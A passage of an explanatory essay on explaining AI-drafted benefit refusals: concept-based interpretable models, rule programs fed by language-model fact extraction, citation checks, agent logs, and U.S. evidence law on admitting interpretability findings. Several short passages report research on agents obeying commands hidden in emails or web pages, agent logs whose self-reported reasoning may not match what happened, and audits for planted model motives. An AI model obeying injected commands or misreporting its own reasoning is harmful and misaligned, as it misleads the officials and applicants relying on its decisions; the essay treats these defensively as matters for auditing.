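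Methods designed to find the document that supports an answer do better. *DataDignity* (2026) reports that its best method ranked the source document in the top ten for 77% of plain queries, averaged over nine models, but for only 44% when the researchers disguised the wording of the queries. An agency could start with a text search of its guidance and past decisions for the 20-metre limit, correct every document that contains it, and tune the model again. If the error persisted, the agency could put the current limit in the prompt while the vendor looked for the cause.

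## Systems built so that reasons and sources are recorded

An agency that searches its files for an outdated walking limit after sending the letter is trying to explain a system whose designers did little to make it explainable. It could instead choose a system that records its reasons and sources as it works.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using models that are interpretable from the start, such as a points table that fits on one page, instead of opaque models with explanations added later. An added explanation is a second, simpler model. It must differ from the first somewhere, or it would be just as hard to follow. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model,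 and that probably no high-stakes decision needs an opaque one.

The argument is persuasive for a credit score based on income and debts, which come as numbers in columns. It is less persuasive for a physiotherapist's report, because nobody has written a one-page table that can take such a report as input. Some developers have responded by building language models that work through named concepts. Others use a language model to read and write text but leave the decision to a program with written rules.

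### A language model with named concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs with about 8 billion weights. Before training it, they had another language model tag millions of passages by topic, then grouped nearly 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 named concepts. Training ties each named concept to its own direction in the model's activations. In ordinary models, researchers have to look for such directions after training and guess what they represent.

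After the last layer, an added component splits the activation into three parts:

activation = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns the 101,196 unnamed concepts without labels, and the remainder is whatever the concepts do not capture. For each token, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. The final step only multiplies and adds, so the score for "refuse" is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the remainder. An auditor could see, for example, that a concept called "walking aids" had added 1.2 to that score.

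Steerling also makes it easier to test the effect of removing part of a file. It was trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens, so it has a learned representation of missing text. Masking the note about the missed appointment therefore gives it a kind of input it was trained on, whereas replacing the note with blank filler may distort an ordinary model's output.

Madsen and colleagues measured how much of the finished model's output comes from the concepts. They added up the sizes of all three contributions, ignoring plus and minus signs, and found that the concepts made up 89.3% of the total. This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so the share a person could read by name is smaller.

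A high average share also doesn't guarantee that the concepts determined the output in a particular case. Suppose the contributions to the two possible words are as follows.

| Word | Concepts | Remainder | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refuse" | 5.0 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| "grant" | 5.2 | −0.6 | 4.6 |

The concepts' share is about 89% for "refuse" and 90% for "grant". The concepts favour a grant, but the remainder changes the result to a refusal. When Madsen and colleagues removed the remainder from a smaller model, its accuracy on a test of choosing sensible sentence endings fell from about 36% to 31%, so they kept the remainder.

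A more serious limit is that the split happens only at the end. The model's 32 layers still turn the file into concept strengths in the usual opaque way. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. If the missed appointment strengthened a concept called "insufficient evidence", the list of contributions would show that concept but not the appointment.

Most of the concepts are also topics rather than legal reasons, so a contribution from "walking distance" would not show that the model had applied the 50-metre rule. A concept's name can also omit some of the information the concept carries. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that includes information about gender, and a "work history" concept could similarly include information about nationality.

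### What the named concepts cost

The basic version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with an average of 57.8% for six open models of similar size. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, compared with 45.4% for five such models. The gap is wider for the version an agency would use. But the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so neither gap isolates the effect of interpretability on performance.

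Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training small models with and without the concept component. They report that the component reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with more computation. This is encouraging for larger models, but Steerling-8B is too weak for difficult case files. Its instruction-following version answered 44.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%.

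Better designs may be possible. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compared several concept-based models the size of GPT-2 and found that one that handles the remainder differently had an advantage over a Steerling-like model. In the model with the advantage, the remainder cannot interfere with the prediction made from the concepts, and changing a concept changes the full model's output in the same way.

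Other approaches are less developed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero. In these models, the parts needed for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that builds activations from a fixed codebook of patterns. Researchers have tested this method only on fairly small models and a few tasks.

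### Similar training text

Steerling-8B comes with a search tool for its training data. The tool's index represents each of about 11 billion training passages as 1,024 numbers that reflect its meaning. The tool converts part of an answer into numbers in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. It could find an advice page that described the old benefit rules in different words, which an exact text search would miss.

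The page might still have had no effect on the letter. Madsen and colleagues write that their method seeks similarity and that they "do not claim training influence", because influence functions would take too much computation at this scale. The numbers in the index also come from a different model, and a small network translates Steerling's activations for comparison with them. The tool therefore shows which passages resemble the answer after translation, which helps find passages that may have influenced it but does not show that any of them did.

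### A program that decides and a model that reads

An agency can avoid much of this difficulty by having a conventional program make the decision instead of a language model. In 1986 Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe a modern version that their company, Aethis, is piloting on UK immigration. A language model drafts formal rules from the legislation and links each one to its source. The rules must pass test cases written by experts before a conventional program applies them to applicants.

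*ABDA-NL* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. A rule engine works out what follows from the facts, while a language model answers questions and translates plain English into formal statements. The user sees each formal statement before deciding whether to apply it.

Simpson and colleagues tested rules with nested exceptions, using an invented law on spacecraft crews. Pilots need 500 flying hours and a licence (*A*), unless they are 60 or older (*B*). Orbital missions cancel the age exemption (*C*), but anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt (*D*). The program evaluates this as:

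*A* is required unless (*B* and not *C*) or *D*

A 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence is exempt because *D* is true, whatever the values of *B* and *C*. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer in 61 of 68 cases under this law. When the researchers ran the other seven cases ten times each, it was wrong all 70 times. But GPT-5.4 made no errors, and by April the model available under the name Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong in only about 1.5% of cases. The program's perfect score is weak evidence, because the test measured agreement with the same formal rules the program was running.

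The better argument for a rule program is that it records the basis for each decision. In the benefit case, the record would contain the 50-metre rule, its source in the statute, the walking distance entered for the applicant, and the result. Given those facts, the recorded justification is also the actual cause of the result. An official can change one fact and see whether the result changes. The program can also list every independent ground for a refusal, so the letter can avoid the mistake in the public housing example. The missed appointment cannot affect the program's decision because no rule mentions it.

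### Did the model read the medical report correctly?

The opacity moves to the rules and facts that the program receives. Simpson and colleagues guarantee only that the program applies its rules correctly, and acknowledge that badly drafted rules produce "incorrect but deterministic results". Experts can at least read a rule, and a single correction then applies to everyone. Facts are harder to check and correct because the model extracts them afresh from every file.

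The program needs the distance the applicant can walk before she has to rest, which neither her form nor the physiotherapist's report states. If the model enters "200 metres" because of the walk to the shop, the program will refuse her claim based on a false figure, even though it accurately records how it reached the decision. Lawyers face a similar risk with summaries of witness testimony. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats such errors as inherent in the technology and focuses on showing reviewers what a summary omits or which of its statements lack support.

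A single extracted fact is still much easier to check than a reasoned refusal. The agency can require the model to quote the passage behind each entry and allow it to answer "not stated". In this case, the agency would respond to "not stated" by asking the physiotherapist instead of issuing a refusal. A reviewer can easily compare the quotation with the entry, but could miss a contradictory passage elsewhere in the file.

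The note about the missed appointment could also influence the extraction, for example by making the model read an ambiguous report less generously. The agency can prevent this by giving the model only the medical documents when it extracts the walking distance. This gives firmer assurance than looking for the note's influence afterwards, because a note the model never received cannot have affected its reading.

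Some rules do not suit this design. If the law allows a late appeal for "good cause", a person or the language model has to judge whether a stay in hospital qualifies before the program can use the answer. If the model makes that judgement, it is in effect back to deciding the case itself.

### Checking a letter against the rules

A rule program can also check reasons that someone else has written. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) describes such a check for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. OpenAI's o1 model translated the regulations and the county's stated reasons into logic, and a program tested whether the two were consistent. In one case, the county had ended a single person's benefits because of excess income. The explanation passed because the person's income of $2,678.41 was above the $2,082 limit.

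Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used 50 real cases and created a faulty version of each by reversing the outcome but keeping the reason, so that excess income, for example, justified an approval. They report that the system was right 97.7% of the time. It was less reliable at identifying the regulation involved, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect. Reversed outcomes are also cruder than the mistakes likely in real letters, which would more often combine a plausible outcome with a slightly wrong reason.

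They stress that a failed check shows a defect in the explanation, not necessarily in the decision. A passed check also does not show that the stated reason actually caused the decision, because the system automates the kind of review that Slosser and Olsen favour.

### Answers with citations

Legal research tools commonly retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. An agency that saves those documents knows which ones the model received, but a cited document may not support the claim attached to it.

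*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source must be real and must also support the claim for the right jurisdiction, date and type of proceeding. A letter could fail this test by accurately quoting guidance on the benefit after the government had replaced that guidance.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which commercial legal research tools that use retrieval hallucinated, making false or unsupported statements, on 17% to 33% of queries. Vendors had advertised some of these tools as hallucination-free. In a separate study, general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of queries. Retrieval seems to help, although the studies are not directly comparable and both tested older models.

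The same paper cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not consistently fall with each new generation. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. By one public count, AI hallucinations have come up in 2,203 court matters, and 1,264 of those date from 2026. That increase may reflect wider use and closer scrutiny as well as model errors.

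Software can catch many bad citations but also raises false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working in several steps, found 84.4% of the errors with an F1 score of 55.0%, figures that together imply about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. All five models tested did poorly on subtle errors.

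A correct citation also does not show that the model used the document rather than what it learned in training. A tester can change the limit in the retrieved guidance from 50 metres to 30, rerun the model and check whether the new letter uses the new limit. If it still applies 50 metres, the guidance was probably not the source.

### Logs of systems that act in many steps

Some agencies may use AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as search and email. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition that humans check an agent much less often than it acts. In a benefit office, an agent might open a file, request medical records, look up guidance, draft a letter and send it to an official for approval. Software outside the model should log each input, each tool call and its result, each approval, and the exact version of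 the model.

Such a log can rule out some causes. If the agent drafted the refusal before opening the physiotherapist's report, the report cannot have influenced that draft. If the agent never opened the report and no official read it, the applicant can argue, without any study of how the model works, that the agency ignored her evidence. But if the agent did open the report, the log does not establish whether the report made a difference.

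A log can also expose interference. Models do not reliably distinguish their instructions from text in the documents they read, so someone can hide a command in an email or web page. Syed and colleagues cite a test of 1,054 such attacks in which an agent based on the older model GPT-4 obeyed the hidden command about a quarter of the time. The log would record both the command and the action that followed.

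Other entries need more caution. If the agent writes that it "considered the medical evidence", that line is more model output and may not match what happened. An approval proves only that an official clicked a button. Approval within 20 seconds of receiving a long draft is evidence against a careful review, but a gap of 20 minutes does not prove that the official read the draft. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue among the weaknesses of systems that rely on human approval.

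A model's name does not reliably identify its version. Simpson and colleagues saw GPT-5.4's score on a set of insurance cases rise from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, although the prompt and version name stayed the same. If an applicant appeals months later, a tester who reruns the applicant's file using the same model name may be testing a different model. The agency therefore needs a fixed version that the vendor agrees to keep available, and a record of the settings.

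### What each design can explain

The table compares the designs by the four kinds of explanation. It assumes that the agency keeps the relevant records.

| Design | Justification | Actual cause | What would have changed the result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with named concepts | The letter's own reasons, which someone must check | Concept contributions at the last step, but not how the file produced them | Found by editing the file or a concept and rerunning the model | Similar training passages, which may have had no influence |
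| Rule program with a model that extracts facts | The rule and the facts applied | Complete for the program, but not for the model's reading of the file | Exact for the facts entered | The statute behind each rule and the passage quoted for each fact |
| Retrieval with citations | The letter's reasons, with references to check | Not shown | Found by editing the file or the documents and rerunning the model | Every document supplied, but not the training data |
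| Agent with a full log | The letter's reasons | What the model received before each step, but not what mattered | Found by rerunning the same version with a change | Every document opened and every tool result |

For the walking benefit, an agency could combine several of these designs. A language model would extract the distance using only the medical documents, a program would apply the 50-metre rule, and a template would produce the letter. A log would record each step. The applicant could then see that the refusal depended on the entry "200 metres" and send evidence that it was wrong.

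The combination works because the benefit depends on a measurable fact. If entitlement depended on whether the applicant's account of her pain was believable, no program could apply the test without a judgement about her account. The agency would need an official to make that judgement, or it would again have to find out what had influenced the model's answer.

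## Whether a court could rely on an interpretability finding

Suppose the agency let the model judge the evidence, and the applicant's lawyer hires an expert to find out why it drafted a refusal. The expert produces an attribution graph in which the note about the missed appointment leads to "refuse", or a ranking of the past decisions that supposedly taught the model to refuse. A judge would first have to decide whether to admit the finding (consider it at all), and then how much weight to give it.

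### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

In U.S. federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

The Supreme Court explained how to judge the reliability of expert testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). It listed five factors: whether the method can be and has been tested, its known or potential error rate, peer review and publication, standards for its use, and general acceptance among specialists. No single factor is decisive. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide.

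These rules do not bind most benefit hearings. The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies receive any oral or documentary evidence at a formal hearing. A court that later reviews the decision usually considers only the agency's record, so the applicant would do best to present the finding at the hearing. Rule 702 would apply directly if she brought a separate federal lawsuit, for example over discrimination. The Daubert factors are a sensible guide to how much weight to give a finding in either setting.

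The table applies them to four kinds of finding about why the model refused her.

| Factor | The model's stated reasons | Input variation | Internal analysis | Influence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Possible, by changing the facts that the reasons mention or omit | Possible, and the other side can repeat it | Possible for single steps, by changing activations | Possible by retraining, but only on small datasets in practice |
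| Error rate | No error rate for case files; rates from planted hints vary widely | Calculable for chance; measurable for misleading edits | No error rate exists | No error rate exists for large pretraining sets |
| Review and publication | Many studies, which often find omissions | Many studies | Published by developers and others, with published criticism | Many studies, mostly on small models |
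| Standards | None | None for language models, but paired testing is a precedent | None | None |
| Acceptance | Not accepted as a reliable record of causes | Accepted as a test of effect | Accepted mainly as a source of hypotheses | Accepted in principle, with accuracy in dispute |

A model's stated reasons would be weak expert evidence of what caused its output, but they can come before a court as the agency's own documents. That happened in the humanities grants case, where nobody had to show that ChatGPT's explanations matched how it had produced its answers.

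Input variation comes closest to meeting the Daubert factors. It resembles the paired tests long used in American housing discrimination cases, in which two people who differ mainly in race ask about the same flat. The expert can also measure how often irrelevant edits produce false positives. Suppose deleting the note lowers refusals by 30 percentage points, and none of 39 irrelevant edits of similar length changes the rate by as much. If the note were no different from the passages changed in those edits, there would be a 1 in 40 chance (2.5%) that deleting it had the largest effect. The other side could still argue that the 39 edits were not comparable to deleting the note.

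Attribution graphs have no comparable figure. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of prompts, but that doesn't measure how often a confident conclusion from a graph is false. To measure that, researchers would have to plant causes in many models, ask experts who don't know the causes to identify them, and count the wrong answers. Anthropic's auditing game was a step towards this, but it measured how often an AI agent found one planted motive, which the agent did in at most 15% of attempts.

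A judge would have good reason to exclude a graph offered alone as proof of why the model refused. The evidence would be stronger if the expert had changed the relevant activations on the applicant's own file and the model had then refused less often. The judge could then rely mainly on the drop in refusals and use the graph to understand why the expert chose those activations.

Influence rankings have the same weakness when they concern pretraining data, because nobody can afford to check them by retraining the model. But if the agency tuned the model on 10,000 of its own decisions, an expert could use a ranking to pick a suspicious batch, repeat the tuning many times with and without that batch, and offer the comparison as evidence.

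A published accuracy figure may not be an error rate either. The American Civil Liberties Union gave the example of ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, in a statement to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules. The company behind ShotSpotter advertises 97% accuracy, but it counts every alert as correct unless a police customer reports a mistake. Chicago's inspector general found that 90.9% of alerts there led police to no gun-related incident. Some of those alerts may have been real shots that left no trace, but how many can't be determined from the advertised figure. A vendor's claim that its model explains itself faithfully needs the same scrutiny.

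### An effect on the rate and the cause of one refusal

A reliable finding may still fail to prove the applicant's case. Suppose the model refuses her in 90% of runs with the note and 60% without it. Without the note, the model grants her application in 40 of every 100 runs, so deleting the note could have reversed at most 40 of every 90 refusals, or 44%. If the note never prevents a refusal, the figure is 30 in 90, or 33%. In both cases, the model would more likely than not have refused her without the note.

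To be sure of passing 50%, the expert would have to show that deleting the note cuts refusals by more than half, to below 45%. Some American courts use similar arithmetic in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, where they require evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk of disease.

Whether this defeats her claim depends on what she must prove. If she must prove that the note changed the outcome, a 30-point effect is too small. If she only has to show that the agency considered a factor the statute excludes, the same effect is strong evidence. The agency could then cite the 60% refusal rate without the note to argue that the error was harmless.

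### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to fill

Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts, and an expert who relies on an AI tool must show that the tool is reliable. But an official could give the court a printout of a natural language autoencoder's description of the model's activations without calling anyone who understands the method. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a starker example in an article presented in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). According to the article, no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

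Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Advisory Committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment on it, with the Department of Justice dissenting. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the two-sentence text published on 15 August 2025. Under that text, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The output of "simple scientific instruments" would be exempt.

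The committee held two hearings in January 2026, and the comment period closed on 16 February. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, reports that the committee had received 59 written comments by then, of which three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. Others feared that the rule would be used to admit AI evidence without an expert.

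On 7 May 2026, the committee considered three redrafts and preferred the middle one. It would replace "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drop the exemption for instruments and require advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee decided not to publish this version and agreed unanimously to discuss it with technical experts and litigators in the autumn.

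That meeting was scheduled for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). Its outcome does not yet appear to be public. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee revives the rule, courts will not apply it soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that the earliest it could take effect was more than three years away.

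### The arguments over the rule

The Department of Justice argues that judges already have the powers they need and that parties rarely offer AI evidence without an expert. It warned that the rule would "create problems where few problems currently exist", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026). A witness at the January hearings of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also thought parties were unlikely to offer such evidence through a non-expert, and quoted a commentary that said doing so would be risky for the party.

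Federal public defenders disagree. Nicole Owens, who heads the defenders' office in Idaho, told the committee that defenders already see AI evidence offered without an expert. Furman reports that Owens distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool's inferences about the owner's relationships. Such first-hand reports are stronger evidence than a prediction that parties are unlikely to try offering AI evidence without an expert.

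In a letter quoted by Law360, Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to the fear that the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert. She wrote that "the status quo already allows this." In May, she told the committee that a judge could currently admit a phone-analysis tool's conclusions through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny, which she considered untenable. She had also suggested limiting the rule to "computer-generated conclusions", which would exclude machines that only copy or transmit data.

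Her answer is persuasive against critics who would leave the law as it is, but less so against the ACLU, which wants the rule to require an expert every time because nobody can cross-examine a document. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the defence-side group Lawyers for Civil Justice raises a related concern that evidence might pass the judge's reliability check and then reach a jury with no expert for the other side to question.

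Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee had doubted that hearsay law could help, because its main remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination. Bellin responds that the existing framework is well suited to sorting the AI statements a court should hear from the rest. One hearsay rule lets a party use statements that its opponent has adopted, so ChatGPT's rationales could still have been evidence against the government in the grants case.

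The notes to the May draft matter more for interpretability than the rule itself. They tell judges to consider whether the training data was representative, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. They also say that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. The notes say this happens when "the machine has developed the ability to program itself". On a literal reading, the presumption would cover every language model, because they all learn their rules in training.

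A party could overcome the presumption by having an expert describe the training and present validation studies with a low error rate. That is a reasonable test of whether an AI summary of medical records is accurate enough to use, but it would not show why the model refused the applicant. A model that is right 98% of the time may still have refused her because of the missed appointment. The rule would also apply only to evidence that a party offers at trial, so an agency might have to prove that a model's summary is reliable before showing it to a jury, but not before using the same model to draft a refusal.

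### What an expert can do with limited access

The available tests depend on what the agency and its vendor hand over. Each row of this table lists access beyond the ability to run the model on altered files.

| Access | What the expert could test |
|---|---|
| The model's answers only | Whether changing a fact changes the refusal rate; whether the model reproduces a known text on request |
| Token probabilities | The same with fewer runs, if the model answers without reasoning first; how strongly it has memorised a passage |
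| The full chain of thought | Whether the reasoning mentions the suspected factor |
| Weights | Gradients, attribution graphs and changes to activations |
| Weights and training data | Matching text, influence estimates and, for small datasets, retraining |

The expert can run the most useful test with the lowest level of access, but still needs the complete prompt. The letter and the case file are not enough, because they leave out the agency's instructions and the retrieved documents.

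An expert without the weights of the agency's model might analyse a similar open-weight model instead, but the results would be weak evidence about the agency's model. When Posner and Saran reran their appeal on newer models, sympathy affected the rulings of some but not others. The analysis could help the expert choose which facts to vary, but the expert would have to test their effect on the agency's model.

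American courts have begun to order disclosure about other kinds of software. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court held that the identity, design, specifications and operation of a facial recognition program were relevant to its reliability. In *People v. Jones* (2023), an Illinois appeals court upheld a ruling that let a defendant seek information from ShotSpotter, whose alert was the only reason the police had stopped him. In the EU, *Dun & Bradstreet* lets a court examine trade secrets without necessarily showing them to the affected person.

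No court appears to have ordered a developer to produce an attribution graph or influence ranking, or ruled on whether to admit one. The closest rulings relied on model outputs. McMahon used ChatGPT's stated rationales to infer the cause of its labels, and the Munich court inferred that the model had memorised lyrics because it reproduced them.

A disclosure order is of little use if the agency doesn't know what software it has. In the ACLU's lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police department designated five witnesses to answer questions about its facial recognition system, but the ACLU still could not learn which version of the software had produced the match. One analyst who testified for the department did not know which algorithms it used.

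### Retired models and random draws

By the time a case reaches court, the vendor may have retired the model the agency used. Tests on a successor show only what the successor does. The applicant's lawyer should therefore ask the agency and the vendor to preserve the exact version as soon as a dispute looks likely. If the model's weights are open, the agency can keep a copy itself.

Even the right version may not write the same letter again, because of the random draw. But the expert's finding concerns the refusal rate, and a second expert who runs the same altered files 1,000 times should get nearly the same rate. An opponent could still call the results irreproducible because individual letters differ, and the May draft's notes list reproducibility among the points for a judge to consider. The expert should therefore record every prompt, setting and result, and report the margin of error.

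If the agency kept the random numbers used to generate the original letter, successfully replaying the generation with one fact changed would be better evidence about that letter than any refusal rate from repeated runs. But changing the file can alter the text from the first few tokens, so the expert would also need to show that edits that shouldn't affect the decision usually leave the refusal in place.

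### Two experts and one refusal

The agency will hire its own expert, and two competent experts can explain the same refusal differently. Suppose the file mentions the missed appointment twice, and either mention is enough to raise the refusal rate from 60% to 90%. The agency's expert could remove one mention at a time, leaving the other in place, and correctly report no change, while the applicant's expert correctly reports a Shapley value of 15 points for each. The judge needs a third figure, the 30-point drop when both are removed, because the applicant's claim is about the missed appointment and not a particular document.

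Opposing experts could also cite different results from the same real study. A lender's expert could cite the almost equal approval rates in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, while a rejected borrower's expert could cite the steering that turned approvals into refusals. For a claim about decisions the model had already made, the approval rates and the individual pairs that changed are better evidence than the steering.

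How an experiment is scored can matter as much as the choice of method. Young scored the same reasoning texts in two ways and found that models acknowledged the professor hint in 53.9% of cases by one and 97.3% by the other. A vendor defending its model would prefer the higher figure.

A rough calculation suggests that two methods of estimating influence could rank the same training data very differently. In tests on GPT-2 small, EK-FAC's predictions correlated at 0.39 with the effects of retraining, and TrackStar's at 0.26. If the two methods' errors were unrelated, their predictions would correlate with each other at only about 0.10 (0.39 × 0.26). Both methods use gradients, so they probably share some errors and agree more than this, but agreement due to shared errors would not make either ranking more accurate.

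An expert can also run many tests and report only the most helpful result. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Selection has already been an issue in court. In the Suno case, GEMA's side entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and chose the most striking output.

A judge can limit this by having the experts agree, before they run any tests, on the question, the edits, the number of runs and the size of effect that would count. Each side should also disclose every test it ran. If the experts cannot agree, Rule 706 allows a federal court to appoint its own. The Vienna court also appointed an expert in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

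### Who pays for the analysis

In American litigation, each side normally pays its own experts, and a person who has just lost a disability benefit can rarely afford one. The computing for input variation is cheap. The test with 39 harmless edits needs 41 versions of the file, including the original and the one without the note, which makes 4,100 runs at 100 per version. If the model reads 20,000 tokens per run at $5 per million and writes 2,000 at $25 per million, the total is $615, probably less than the cost of the expert's time.

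Internal analysis takes far more work, because someone must first train a substitute or an autoencoder for that particular model and then spend hours on each graph. Estimating the influence of pretraining data would require gradients for billions of documents. Only the developer is likely to have the data and computers to produce them, so in practice the applicant would be relying on the company whose model she is challenging.

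Studying the model instead of a single letter could spread the cost over many claims. If the agency uses the same version for every claim, a regulator or a group of claimants could pay once to test, on several hundred files, whether missed appointments make refusals more likely. Each applicant would then need only a short test on her own file. The agency could also run the larger study before it starts using the model, when it still has access to the version it is buying and can make the vendor's cooperation a condition of the contract.
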